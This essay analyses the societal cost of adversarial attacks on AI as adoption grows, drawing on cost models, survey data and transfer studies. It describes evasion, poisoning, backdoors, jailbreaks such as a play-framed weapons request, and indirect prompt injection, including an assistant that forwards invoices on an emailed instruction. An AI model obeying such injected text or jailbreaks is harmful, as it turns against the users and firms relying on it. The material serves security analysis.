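# The societal cost of adversarial vulnerabilities in AI as dependence on AI grows

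## What an adversarial weakness is, and what it means to depend on an AI system

An adversarial weakness is a flaw that lets someone deliberately make an AI system fail by choosing its inputs or altering the data it learned from. Researchers found such flaws in spam filters in the 2000s and in the neural networks behind modern AI about a decade later. The field that studies them, adversarial machine learning, produced more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and mid-2024. Over the same period, firms, hospitals and governments handed more of their work to AI systems. This raises the question of whether a flaw that does little harm in a laboratory does much more once many people rely on the system.

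### Why average accuracy says little about attacks

Every AI system also makes unintended mistakes. A program that reads cheques will misread a smudged one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes such errors from the field. An ordinary error occurs by chance, whether the cheque is for ten pounds or ten thousand. An attacker looks for the input the system handles worst, uses it when a failure would benefit them most, and sends it again once it has worked.

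Suppose the cheque reader errs once in a thousand times and handles a million cheques a year. That makes 1,000 errors, most of them small, and the bank can budget for them. Now suppose a fraudster finds a way of printing cheques that makes the program read an extra zero, and pays in 100 of them. The program misreads all 100, but its measured accuracy only drops from 99.9% to 99.89%. Nobody would notice that drop, though those 100 errors may well cost more than the other 1,000 together. Accuracy is an average over the inputs that ordinary users send. Security against an attacker depends on the worst result among the inputs the attacker can send, which can be terrible even when average accuracy is high.

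### Evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks

An evasion attack changes the input at the time of use so that the system gives a wrong output. The standard mathematical description comes from work on images. Write x for the original picture, F for the model, and δ (delta) for the change the attacker adds. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on image-recognition systems, set out the attacker's problem like this:

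choose δ to maximise D( F(x), F(x + δ) ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D measures how much the attack changes the output, and ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change to the input. Epsilon (ε) caps that size, usually at a level where a person would still see the same picture.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a robin, which the image classifier VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. When they change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, the classifier mislabels the bird. Their technique, called the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then changes the value by the full amount allowed in that direction. Each change has little effect alone, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and the small increases in error add up.

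A poisoning attack alters training data so that the trained system misbehaves. Spam filters learn from incoming mail, so spammers write part of the filters' training data. An attacker can send spam full of everyday words until the filter learns to treat those words as a sign of spam and starts blocking legitimate email. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning of spam filters to 2008. In a variant known as a backdoor, the attacker adds a pattern, such as a small mark in the corner, to some of the training images, and later puts the same mark on any image they want the system to misread.

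Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take their instructions as ordinary text, which makes two further kinds of attack possible. Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, one message contains a line telling the reader to forward the latest invoices to a certain address, and the assistant forwards them. Injection is called indirect when the text is in an email, document or web page that the model reads. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking for weapon instructions written as a scene from a play.

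People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, objected when an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy classified jailbreaks as prompt injection. The distinction matters here because the two attacks harm different people. An indirect injection typically harms the person or firm using the model. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on the developer or on third parties.

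The formula with epsilon fits neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can change them slightly and calculate the effect, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Words are discrete, and no word lies one per cent of the way from "approve" to "reject". The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it should affect the output. Adding "not" to a contract is a tiny edit that should change the output, but an injected instruction should have no effect even if it fills a page with visible text. A jailbreak doesn't even have an original input x to change, since the attacker writes the entire input. Researchers who test language models therefore can't search all changes up to size epsilon, so they try a collection of attacks and count how many work.

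Radanliev, Santos and Maple take the complaint further in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), arguing that the usual definition assumes a static model that receives one input and gives one output. An AI agent, which takes actions such as sending messages, spending money or running code, works in a loop, so a small early error can grow through later steps. This seems right, but their argument is conceptual, and the only attacks they ran were two classic ones against image classifiers.

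### What the attacker knows and can change

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence they must beat, as white-box. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as any customer of an online service can, and Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks the most practical. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know a model's architecture but not the numbers it learned in training.

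An attacker who can only query a model can still attack it effectively. They can send many slightly different queries and estimate from the answers which changes help. They can also build an attack using full knowledge of a similar model, then try it on the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of attacks built against one model to work on others. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives everyone white-box access to that model, and possibly a head start on attacking related models.

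What the attacker can change matters just as much. Someone standing beside a road can alter a sign but not the car's training data, whereas a company that supplies labelled photographs for training can do the reverse. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, depends on all of these assumptions. Guo and colleagues note that a larger epsilon usually raises the rate but makes the change easier to spot. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if they were measured under the same threat model.

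Criminals also use AI as a tool, for example to draft a fraudulent email or imitate a company director's voice on the telephone. If a person falls for such a fraud, the harm doesn't come from depending on AI, because no AI system has failed and the victim would have been just as exposed without using any. If a doctored photograph makes a bank's automatic face check accept the wrong person, the harm does come from dependence, because the bank relied on the check. Jailbreaks are a borderline case, since the attacker defeats an AI system in order to use it as a tool. Stealing the password to a model's server is ordinary hacking, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to cybersecurity.

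### Four measures of dependence

Dependence means how much people decide or do through an AI system, and how hard they would find it to do without it. Four quantities make it measurable:

1. The share of decisions that pass through AI. Of all the loan applications or scans an organisation handles, how many does a model process?
2. The authority of the AI system, from suggesting an answer, through deciding subject to human approval, to acting alone.
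3. The number of users who share one model, and whom a single attack might therefore reach.
4. The state of the fallback: the people, skills or older systems that can take over when the AI system fails.

The share of work an AI system handles can vary independently of its authority to act without human approval. A hospital may run every scan through a model while a radiologist still makes every diagnosis. A trading firm may let a model trade without human approval, but only with a small part of the firm's money.

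Official statistics offer only a proxy for the first quantity, the share of firms that use AI at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put this share between 17% and 20% of American businesses from December 2025 to early May 2026. By the two weeks ending 4 October it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. For firms with 250 or more staff, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7% in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The higher rate among big firms matters for dependence because what they do affects more people. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the share of firms using AI around the turn of the year rises from 18% to 32% when each firm is weighted by the size of its workforce.

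Longer trends are hard to read because the Bureau has changed its question. In November 2025 it broadened the question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it has asked firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and Willison wonders how that will affect the answers.

British figures show faster growth. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. Its main result, as reported in Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026), is that 32% of businesses with five or more employees used AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

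Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Part of the spread comes from differences in which businesses are covered, as *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains. Ramp's payments index, which stood at 55.9% that month, covers only businesses in the company's own transaction data. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, but 36% of respondents came from organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The official counts are a safer guide to the economy as a whole.

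Use is also still shallow in most places. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Individual workers are ahead of many of their employers in using AI. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), 41% of American workers were using generative AI for work by November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024.

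As for how much authority firms give AI, the Census working paper found that 66% of firms using it did so only to augment tasks. Saxton reports that 81% of British businesses using AI checked its outputs, down from 84% in 2025, and that 8% of medium-sized firms did no checking. The three-point fall could be chance in a survey of this size, and the doubling of AI use from 16% to 32% of businesses matters more. If every user that did not report checking is counted as unchecked, the share of all businesses using AI unchecked rose from about 2.6% (16% of 16%) to about 6.1% (19% of 32%), so unchecked use can more than double while the average user's habits hardly change.

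Finance has a more direct measure. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms how much each use of AI made decisions on its own. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, that 2% were fully autonomous, and that most uses were in areas of low importance to the firm. Those shares are a baseline from before the recent growth in AI agents. The two regulators have since run a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

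### The claim that wider use makes attacks more costly

Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, write that as AI systems become "more integral to the running of society", new vulnerabilities may appear for bad actors to exploit. They cite an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly changed an image of a stop sign and a trained model classified it as a yield sign. They suggest that someone could use stickers or paint to target a self-driving car in the same way, and that with wider deployment "these kinds of attacks could have more catastrophic consequences", for example in hospital diagnosis or transport.

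The step from an altered image file to a painted sign is an inference, since an attack in the street has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle. Whittlestone and Clarke use "may" and "could" to make a conditional claim about consequences, and they don't estimate how often anyone will attack. Vassilev and colleagues give an official version that distinguishes two effects, either of which could happen without the other. Failures become more likely as AI systems meet more hostile settings, and each failure does more damage as the systems move into higher-stakes work.

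Both versions assume that the weakness remains once use has spread. Vassilev and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning methods, and developers adopt defences because they appear to work. One safeguard is to keep a person in charge of the final decision, but Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that this will last, given commercial pressure to deploy more autonomous systems whose decisions may be too fast or too obscure for anyone to oversee. The 2026 figures suggest that most firms have not reached that point, so the doubt is about where practice is heading.

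They make the same argument about accidents. If most cars drove themselves, bad weather that confused one vision system could crash many cars at once. Wider use therefore increases the harm from failures in general, so growing harm from attacks would not by itself be a reason to single attacks out. There would be a reason if failures caused by attackers did more harm than ordinary ones, or if the gap between the two widened as dependence grew.

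## How dependence turns a weakness into a cost

A firm can train an AI system to resist attacks, but the system then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system and how much more a successful attack costs than an ordinary error. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) presents a short cost model of this trade-off and advises most companies against training for robustness. A revised version from 2025 uses the same equations. With some corrections, those equations also give the conditions under which growing dependence on AI would overturn the advice.

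### The break-even loss of accuracy

A robust model is one that an attacker cannot easily subvert. The usual way to build one is to attack the model repeatedly during training and correct it each time, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Ordinary models rely partly on fragile patterns in the data, which help with inputs that haven't been tampered with but which an attacker can fake. A robust model has to do without these patterns, so it tends to be less accurate.

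The cost model needs five quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the ordinary model when nobody is attacking it.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy the firm gives up by making the model robust.
- C is the cost of an ordinary error.
- k is the harm ratio, the cost of an error that an attacker causes divided by the cost of an ordinary one. An attacker's success therefore costs kC.

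Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its average cost per input is then

C(1 − p)(1 − A) + kCp

The first term covers honest inputs that the model gets wrong by chance, and the second covers attacks. For the robust model the average cost is

C(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kCp(1 − A + z)

The robust model makes more ordinary errors, but it gets an attacker's input wrong only as often as anyone else's. If the two costs are equal, C cancels and the rest simplifies to

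kp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

On the left is what the firm saves on attacks, and on the right is what it loses on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The second equation is misprinted in both versions of the original. It shows the cost of an ordinary error alone, where the algebra requires that cost multiplied by z. The misprint does not affect the result that Raff and colleagues go on to use, z = pA when both kinds of error cost the same, because that result follows from the correct equation.

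Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack in every hundred inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error (k = 1), a robust version is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of less than one percentage point. They concede that equal costs are unrealistic. When a bank's model wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the borrower may return the money or a court may order it, but a fraudster who has tricked the model will already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues think the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude, which would greatly change how much accuracy is worth giving up. The table gives the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.

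| Harm ratio (k) | 1 attack in 10,000 inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 48 |

How much sacrifice is justified depends mostly on the product of k and p, so an attack that is a hundred times rarer but does a hundred times more harm justifies about the same sacrifice.

In the bottom right corner, the firm should prefer a model that is right 47% of the time to an ordinary model that is right 95% of the time. Among a million inputs, the ordinary model makes 49,500 ordinary errors, but the 10,000 attacks on it do as much harm as a million ordinary errors. In practice, a firm in that position would stop using the model. The equations omit this option, and a firm that has come to depend on the system may no longer have it.

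Raff and colleagues' equation implies that, for a given z, robustness saves more when the ordinary model is more accurate, because the robust version then gets fewer of the attackers' inputs wrong. This contradicts their statement that robustness brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate.

### How many decisions it takes to recover the fixed cost

Building the robust model also has a fixed cost, D. Raff and colleagues add D to their equation but set it against the cost of a single prediction, and they print a minus sign where their own solution needs a plus. If N is the number of decisions the model makes, robustness pays when

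N × C × [kp(A − z) − (1 − p)z] > D

Suppose a model is 95% accurate, an ordinary error costs $10, an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much (k = 100), and one input in a thousand is an attack. Attacks then cost an average of $1 per decision. A robust version costs $1 million to build and is 93% accurate on both attacks and honest inputs. It saves 93 cents per decision on attacks and loses 20 cents to extra mistakes on honest inputs. The firm gains 73 cents per decision and recovers its $1 million after about 1.4 million decisions.

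That assumes the robust model treats an attack like any other input. If half the attacks still succeed, the saving falls to 50 cents and the net gain to 30 cents, so the firm needs 3.3 million decisions to break even. If the robust model stops fewer than about a fifth of attacks, it never pays for itself, however much the firm uses it.

Growth in N therefore has a limited effect. Ten times as many decisions bring ten times the savings and ten times the extra mistakes, so the gain per decision is still 73 cents. Only the fixed cost per decision shrinks, from $1 over a million decisions to 10 cents over ten million. If the robust model had lost ten points of accuracy instead of two, it would save 85 cents per decision but lose $1, so each new decision would add 15 cents to the loss.

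The fixed cost may also recur, since a firm that retrains its model every quarter has to recover D every quarter. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at up to $100,000, and a hundred or a thousand times that would be $10 million or $100 million. At 73 cents per decision, the firm would need about 14 million or 140 million decisions to recover that. These figures rest on research from 2018 and 2019, so they are a rough guide at best.

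Only decisions made by the same model count towards N. If a thousand firms each use their own model to make 10,000 decisions, the total is ten million, but no single firm comes close to recovering $1 million. If they all use one supplier's model, the supplier pays D once. Sharing a model makes robustness cheaper, but it also exposes all its users to the same attack.

### Which kinds of dependence raise the stakes

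Passing a larger share of decisions through AI increases N but does not directly affect k or p. When AI use among British businesses doubled in a year, about twice as many firms became exposed to attacks. The total cost of attacks could be expected to double too, but a firm that was already using AI had no new reason to make its model robust. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence that robustness has become more worthwhile.

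Giving a system more powers, by contrast, tends to raise k. Suppose a firm lets an assistant that drafts letters pay invoices as well. Few of the assistant's ordinary errors will involve a payment, so their average cost rises only slightly, but an attacker will target the payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports a similar point from researchers at the security company Forcepoint, that the impact of a prompt injection grows with the privileges of the AI system that reads it.

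Removing human approval also gives a system more authority, but it can lower the harm ratio, k. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten ordinary errors but only half of all attacks, since attackers design their inputs to look right. Without the reviewer, an ordinary error costs $10 and an attack $1,000, so k is 100. With the reviewer, the averages are $1 and $500, so k is 500. Removing the reviewer therefore lowers k from 500 to 100 but doubles the average cost of an attack. In the running example, it also raises the gain from a robust model from about 45 cents per decision to 73. A firm therefore needs to look at the costs in dollars as well as the harm ratio.

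A weak fallback raises the cost of every failure, whether an attack or an accident caused it. It raises k only if attacks disable a system for longer than accidents do.

Dependence can raise p by making attacks more profitable. Google searched an archive of the public web for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments. Google's researchers expect more and better attacks, because capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. This is a plausible reason for attacks to increase with dependence, but a count of malicious pages doesn't measure p. If attacks on a system rise by 32% while honest use doubles, p falls by about a third. Total damage still rises by 32%, but each decision benefits less from robustness.

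A firm can estimate its own p by checking a random sample of predictions by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend. This puts an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. If auditors check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the firm can be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. But with k at 100, an attack rate just under that limit would still justify giving up more than eight points of accuracy. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, and the method works only if the auditors can recognise attacks.

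### How far the model's assumptions hold

In practice, many attacks on ordinary models fail. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. At a success rate of 33%, attacks in the running example cost 33 cents per decision instead of $1. The gain from the robust model drops from 73 cents per decision to 6, and the firm needs about 17 million decisions to recover its money. The example assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model and that none beats the robust one. Both assumptions make robustness look better than it is, so relaxing them strengthens the advice to most companies. But a low success rate protects a firm less when attempts are free, because attackers can keep trying.

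The weakest part of the argument is the values that Raff and colleagues assign to p. They rate each type of attack under each threat model by judgment, using words such as "low", "medium" and "large". They treat evasion attacks by outsiders with limited knowledge as realistic, but rate the cost of a successful one anywhere from low to high, so k is uncertain for these attacks. For poisoning attacks, they put p near zero and the cost at "large", then conclude that the risk is near zero. That doesn't follow, because a large k can offset a small p. If one input in 100,000 is an attack and k is 10,000, the product of k and p is 0.1, the same as in the running example, where robustness was worthwhile.

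The equations also add up errors as if each happened separately. This doesn't change the average cost, but it leaves out the risk of many errors happening at once. Suppose a firm suffers 1,000 successful attacks a year at $1,000 each, which cost it $1 million a year. If it instead suffers none for nine years and 10,000 in the tenth, the average is the same, but the firm loses $10 million in one year and may not survive.

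The average does change if errors cost more when they arrive together. If the firm's staff are overwhelmed in the tenth year and each error costs $2,000 instead of $1,000, the average rises to $2 million a year, just as if k had doubled. Evidence from cyberattacks in general suggests that very large losses do occur. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms from $4.4 million to $19 million. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dataminr found clusters of incidents in 2025 with losses of around $100 million and even above $1 billion. Dataminr sells risk alerts, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and these were not specifically attacks on AI systems.

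A few disasters don't account for most of the cost of cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, cites a high estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware outbreak in 2017, and puts the yearly cost of all cybercrime at more than ten times that. Adding up the costs of separate errors may therefore estimate the total cost to the economy fairly well, but it may still mislead a firm that could suffer one very large loss.

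### Why published totals do not measure attacks on AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records losses of $893,346,472 from 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related" that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025. This is not a total for the cost of adversarial vulnerabilities, because the label means only that a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. About 71% of the money, $632 million, was lost to investment scams, which did not involve the failure of an AI system. In some of these scams, for example, a video shows a fake celebrity recommending a fund.

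The figure isn't a reliable count of AI-assisted fraud either. Some people who mention AI may be wrong about its role, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved. Malware and data breaches at organisations, which are among the categories closest to an attack on a computer system, make up less than $6 million of the total. Even in those categories, a reference to AI could mean that the attacker used AI.

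Estimates of global losses often start from complaints like these. Lukosiute and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the $16.6 billion of losses from all internet crime that the FBI recorded for 2024. They multiply by 10, assuming victims report one crime in ten, and by 3.8, because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. The result is about $630 billion, but it would be about $70 billion if victims reported nine crimes in ten. Multiplying by the same 10 and 3.8 would turn the FBI's $893 million into $34 billion, which would still consist mostly of scams against people, even though it would look like a global estimate.

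Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They think some security companies inflate their figures for publicity. Their own estimate, based mainly on surveys of victims, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They warn that the data are too poor to reveal any increase due to AI. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year but stay well within that range. Their estimate also covers all cybercrime and does not count attacks on AI systems separately.

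IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on a study of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach, of which roughly one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications. The average loss across all breaches was $4.99 million, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. IBM, which sells security products, also reports that AI-driven attacks add $1 million to the cost of a breach, but that figure is about criminals who use AI as a tool.

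The harm ratio k compares an attacker's success with an ordinary mistake by the same AI system. IBM's averages of $5.89 million and $4.99 million compare one kind of breach with breaches in general, so their ratio, 1.2, is not an estimate of k. The averages also don't isolate adversarial weaknesses. IBM traces many of the AI incidents to familiar faults such as badly configured cloud services, and 92% of the organisations that reported an AI incident lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems.

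There is no reliable estimate of total losses from attacks on AI systems. Calculating one with Lukosiute and colleagues' method would require the average cost of an attack, the number of organisations exposed and the share of them that suffer an attack each year. IBM's averages give a rough estimate of the cost, though they cover only firms that had a breach, and official surveys count the firms that use AI. The share of those firms that suffer a successful attack is still missing. Lukosiute and colleagues took the equivalent figure for cybercrime against businesses from a representative British government survey. Asking about attacks on AI systems in such a survey would begin to fill the gap.

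## Why shared models and lost fallbacks make one attack cost more

The break-even model calculates the cost of attacks on one firm at a time. An attack on a shared AI model can hit all its users at once, and the damage depends on whether they can still do the work another way.

### One flaw in 1,000 hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to read scans, and each model has a flaw that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting in any year. If all the hospitals share one model, an attack hits all 1,000 in one year out of a hundred on average, which works out to 10 hospitals a year. If the hospitals divide evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 are hit in the same year only if attackers exploit all ten flaws. The chance of that is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion.

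If 1,000 hospitals are split evenly among ten models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Attacks would then disable 100 hospitals about once a decade. If all the hospitals shared one model, an attack would disable all 1,000 about once a century. This is worse, because hospitals recover more slowly when they are all waiting for the same help. If 50 teams of specialists can each restore one hospital a day, they need two days to restore 100 hospitals, and the average wait is 1.5 days. To restore 1,000, they need 20 days, and the average wait is 10.5 days.

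| | One shared model | Ten unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals attacked per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one successful attack in a year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail in the same year | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Average hospital-days lost per year | 105 | about 15 |

Patients face a similar shortage. If 100 of 1,000 hospitals can't read scans, the other 900 can cover for them by each taking on about 11% more work, but if all 1,000 fail at once, patients have no other hospital to go to.

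The example assumes that the chance of an attack stays at 1% however many hospitals use the model, which is doubtful. If an attacker has to spend $2 million to find a flaw and can extort $5,000 from each hospital, attacking a model used by 100 hospitals yields $500,000 and isn't worthwhile, but attacking one used by 1,000 yields $5 million. However, the supplier of a widely used model can also spend more on defending it, so sharing a model could raise or lower the 1% chance.

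### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known failure of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither AI nor an attacker was involved. The affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the computers were crashing every time they started, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million.

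Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that one faulty CrowdStrike file directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That is about 1% of what Lukosiute and colleagues estimate all cybercrime costs the world each year. An attacker could have done more damage by choosing the worst moment and leaving the file in place. But CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. Most AI models don't have that access, so the estimate is a guide to what a shared failure can cost rather than a forecast for AI.

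### How independent the suppliers are

A small number of general-purpose models underpin AI applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. A flaw in one of them could therefore cause failures in several sectors at once. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, also named reliance on a few outside suppliers as one of AI's main risks to the financial system. In a Bank of England survey from the same month, the top three AI model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers named.

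There is also some evidence of diversity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes businesses that spread their work over hundreds of models from dozens of providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, reports that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with a second provider. It also lists weaknesses that a second provider wouldn't remove, such as poisoned data that reaches every developer, or a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

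Models from different companies may also have been trained on the answers of the same, usually stronger, model, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this spreads weaknesses. Its measure is the smallest number of different attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. If the chosen share is all of a group of ten, the measure is 0.1 when one attack breaks every model and 1 when each model needs its own attack.

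Researchers took eight open models from five developers and searched for strings of text that jailbreak them when added to a harmful request. Breaking all eight took an average of 5.4 different strings. That number fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7.

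Some of this may be because the training made each model easier to break. In a third group, of ten small models, the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%, but the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, so the models had also come to share more weaknesses. The attackers had white-box access to every model.

### Attacks that transfer between commercial models

Attacks also transfer between models that companies keep closed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models of 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

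The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction, and none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic in how language models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks also work on weaker models. One set of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the model it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

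To apply these results to the hospital example, suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks the strongest of the ten models, and a 60% chance that the same attack works on each of the other nine. On average, the attack would also break 5.4 of the others and reach 640 hospitals. The chance that it breaks all ten is about 1 in 10,000 a year (0.01 × 0.6⁹). That is a hundredth of the risk with one shared model, but far higher than the 1 in 10²⁰ chance if the models failed independently.

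Attacks probably transfer less well in practice than they did in the competition. Contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, and they could read the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker seldom can. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, that had similar results. The paper also reports that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did. A hospital whose backup model comes from its main supplier is therefore less well protected than one whose backup comes from a competitor.

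Some attacks hardly transfer. Researchers have altered images so that they jailbreak a language model that reads pictures, but the images rarely work on other such models, even when designed against eight models at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks can transfer among these models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. The proposed explanation is that each model translates pictures into its own internal code, so an image attack that fits one model's code usually doesn't fit another's, while all the models read the same words. Attacks on simpler image classifiers often transfer, so hospitals can't rely on image attacks failing to spread from one model to another.

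### How often models make the same mistake

There is more evidence about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, and it also indicates how alike models are. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure called outcome homogenization, which is the share of people whom every system fails divided by the share that chance would predict. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, chance predicts that 1% will be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual share is 3%, the measure is 3.

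Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples from one source, though they were no less accurate. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes, had mixed effects on shared failures. In a test on face photographs, systems adapted from a shared model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch.

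Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among AI agents in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from one company.

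If this continues, changing supplier will give less protection as models improve. Taking a vote among several models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

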